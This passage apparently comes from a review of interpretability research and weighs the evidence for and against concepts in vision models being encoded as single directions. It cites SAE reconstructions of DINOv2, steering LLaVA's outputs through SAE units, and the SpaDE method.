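Defenders of single directions can accept that some concepts don't fit one perfectly. They can still cite the human tests and how much accuracy a network keeps when its activations are rebuilt from single directions. The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructs DINOv2's activations as a sum of single directions, and replacing the activations with this reconstruction lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

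Interventions add causal evidence. Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the value of a unit for pencils, the poem turned into a text about pencils. They did the same with 1,000 units, this time asking LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The intervention raised the average similarity between that word and the images that most activate the unit from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of image and class name score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283. Setting a unit to a high fixed value tests only the top of its range, so the unit may still have a different meaning at intermediate values.

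SpaDE itself supports part of the defence. Hindupur and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a ReLU SAE whose weights and constants change from one region to the next, so single directions describe it exactly within a region. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far a direction keeps its meaning. The artificial clusters prove that a ReLU unit can miss a concept completely, and small recurrent networks use codes that depend on magnitude. For photographs, the evidence against single directions is so far indirect. It consists of SpaDE's better match to ten classes and the geometry of DINOv2's representations, and neither identifies a visual concept that a network detects only at intermediate values along a direction.
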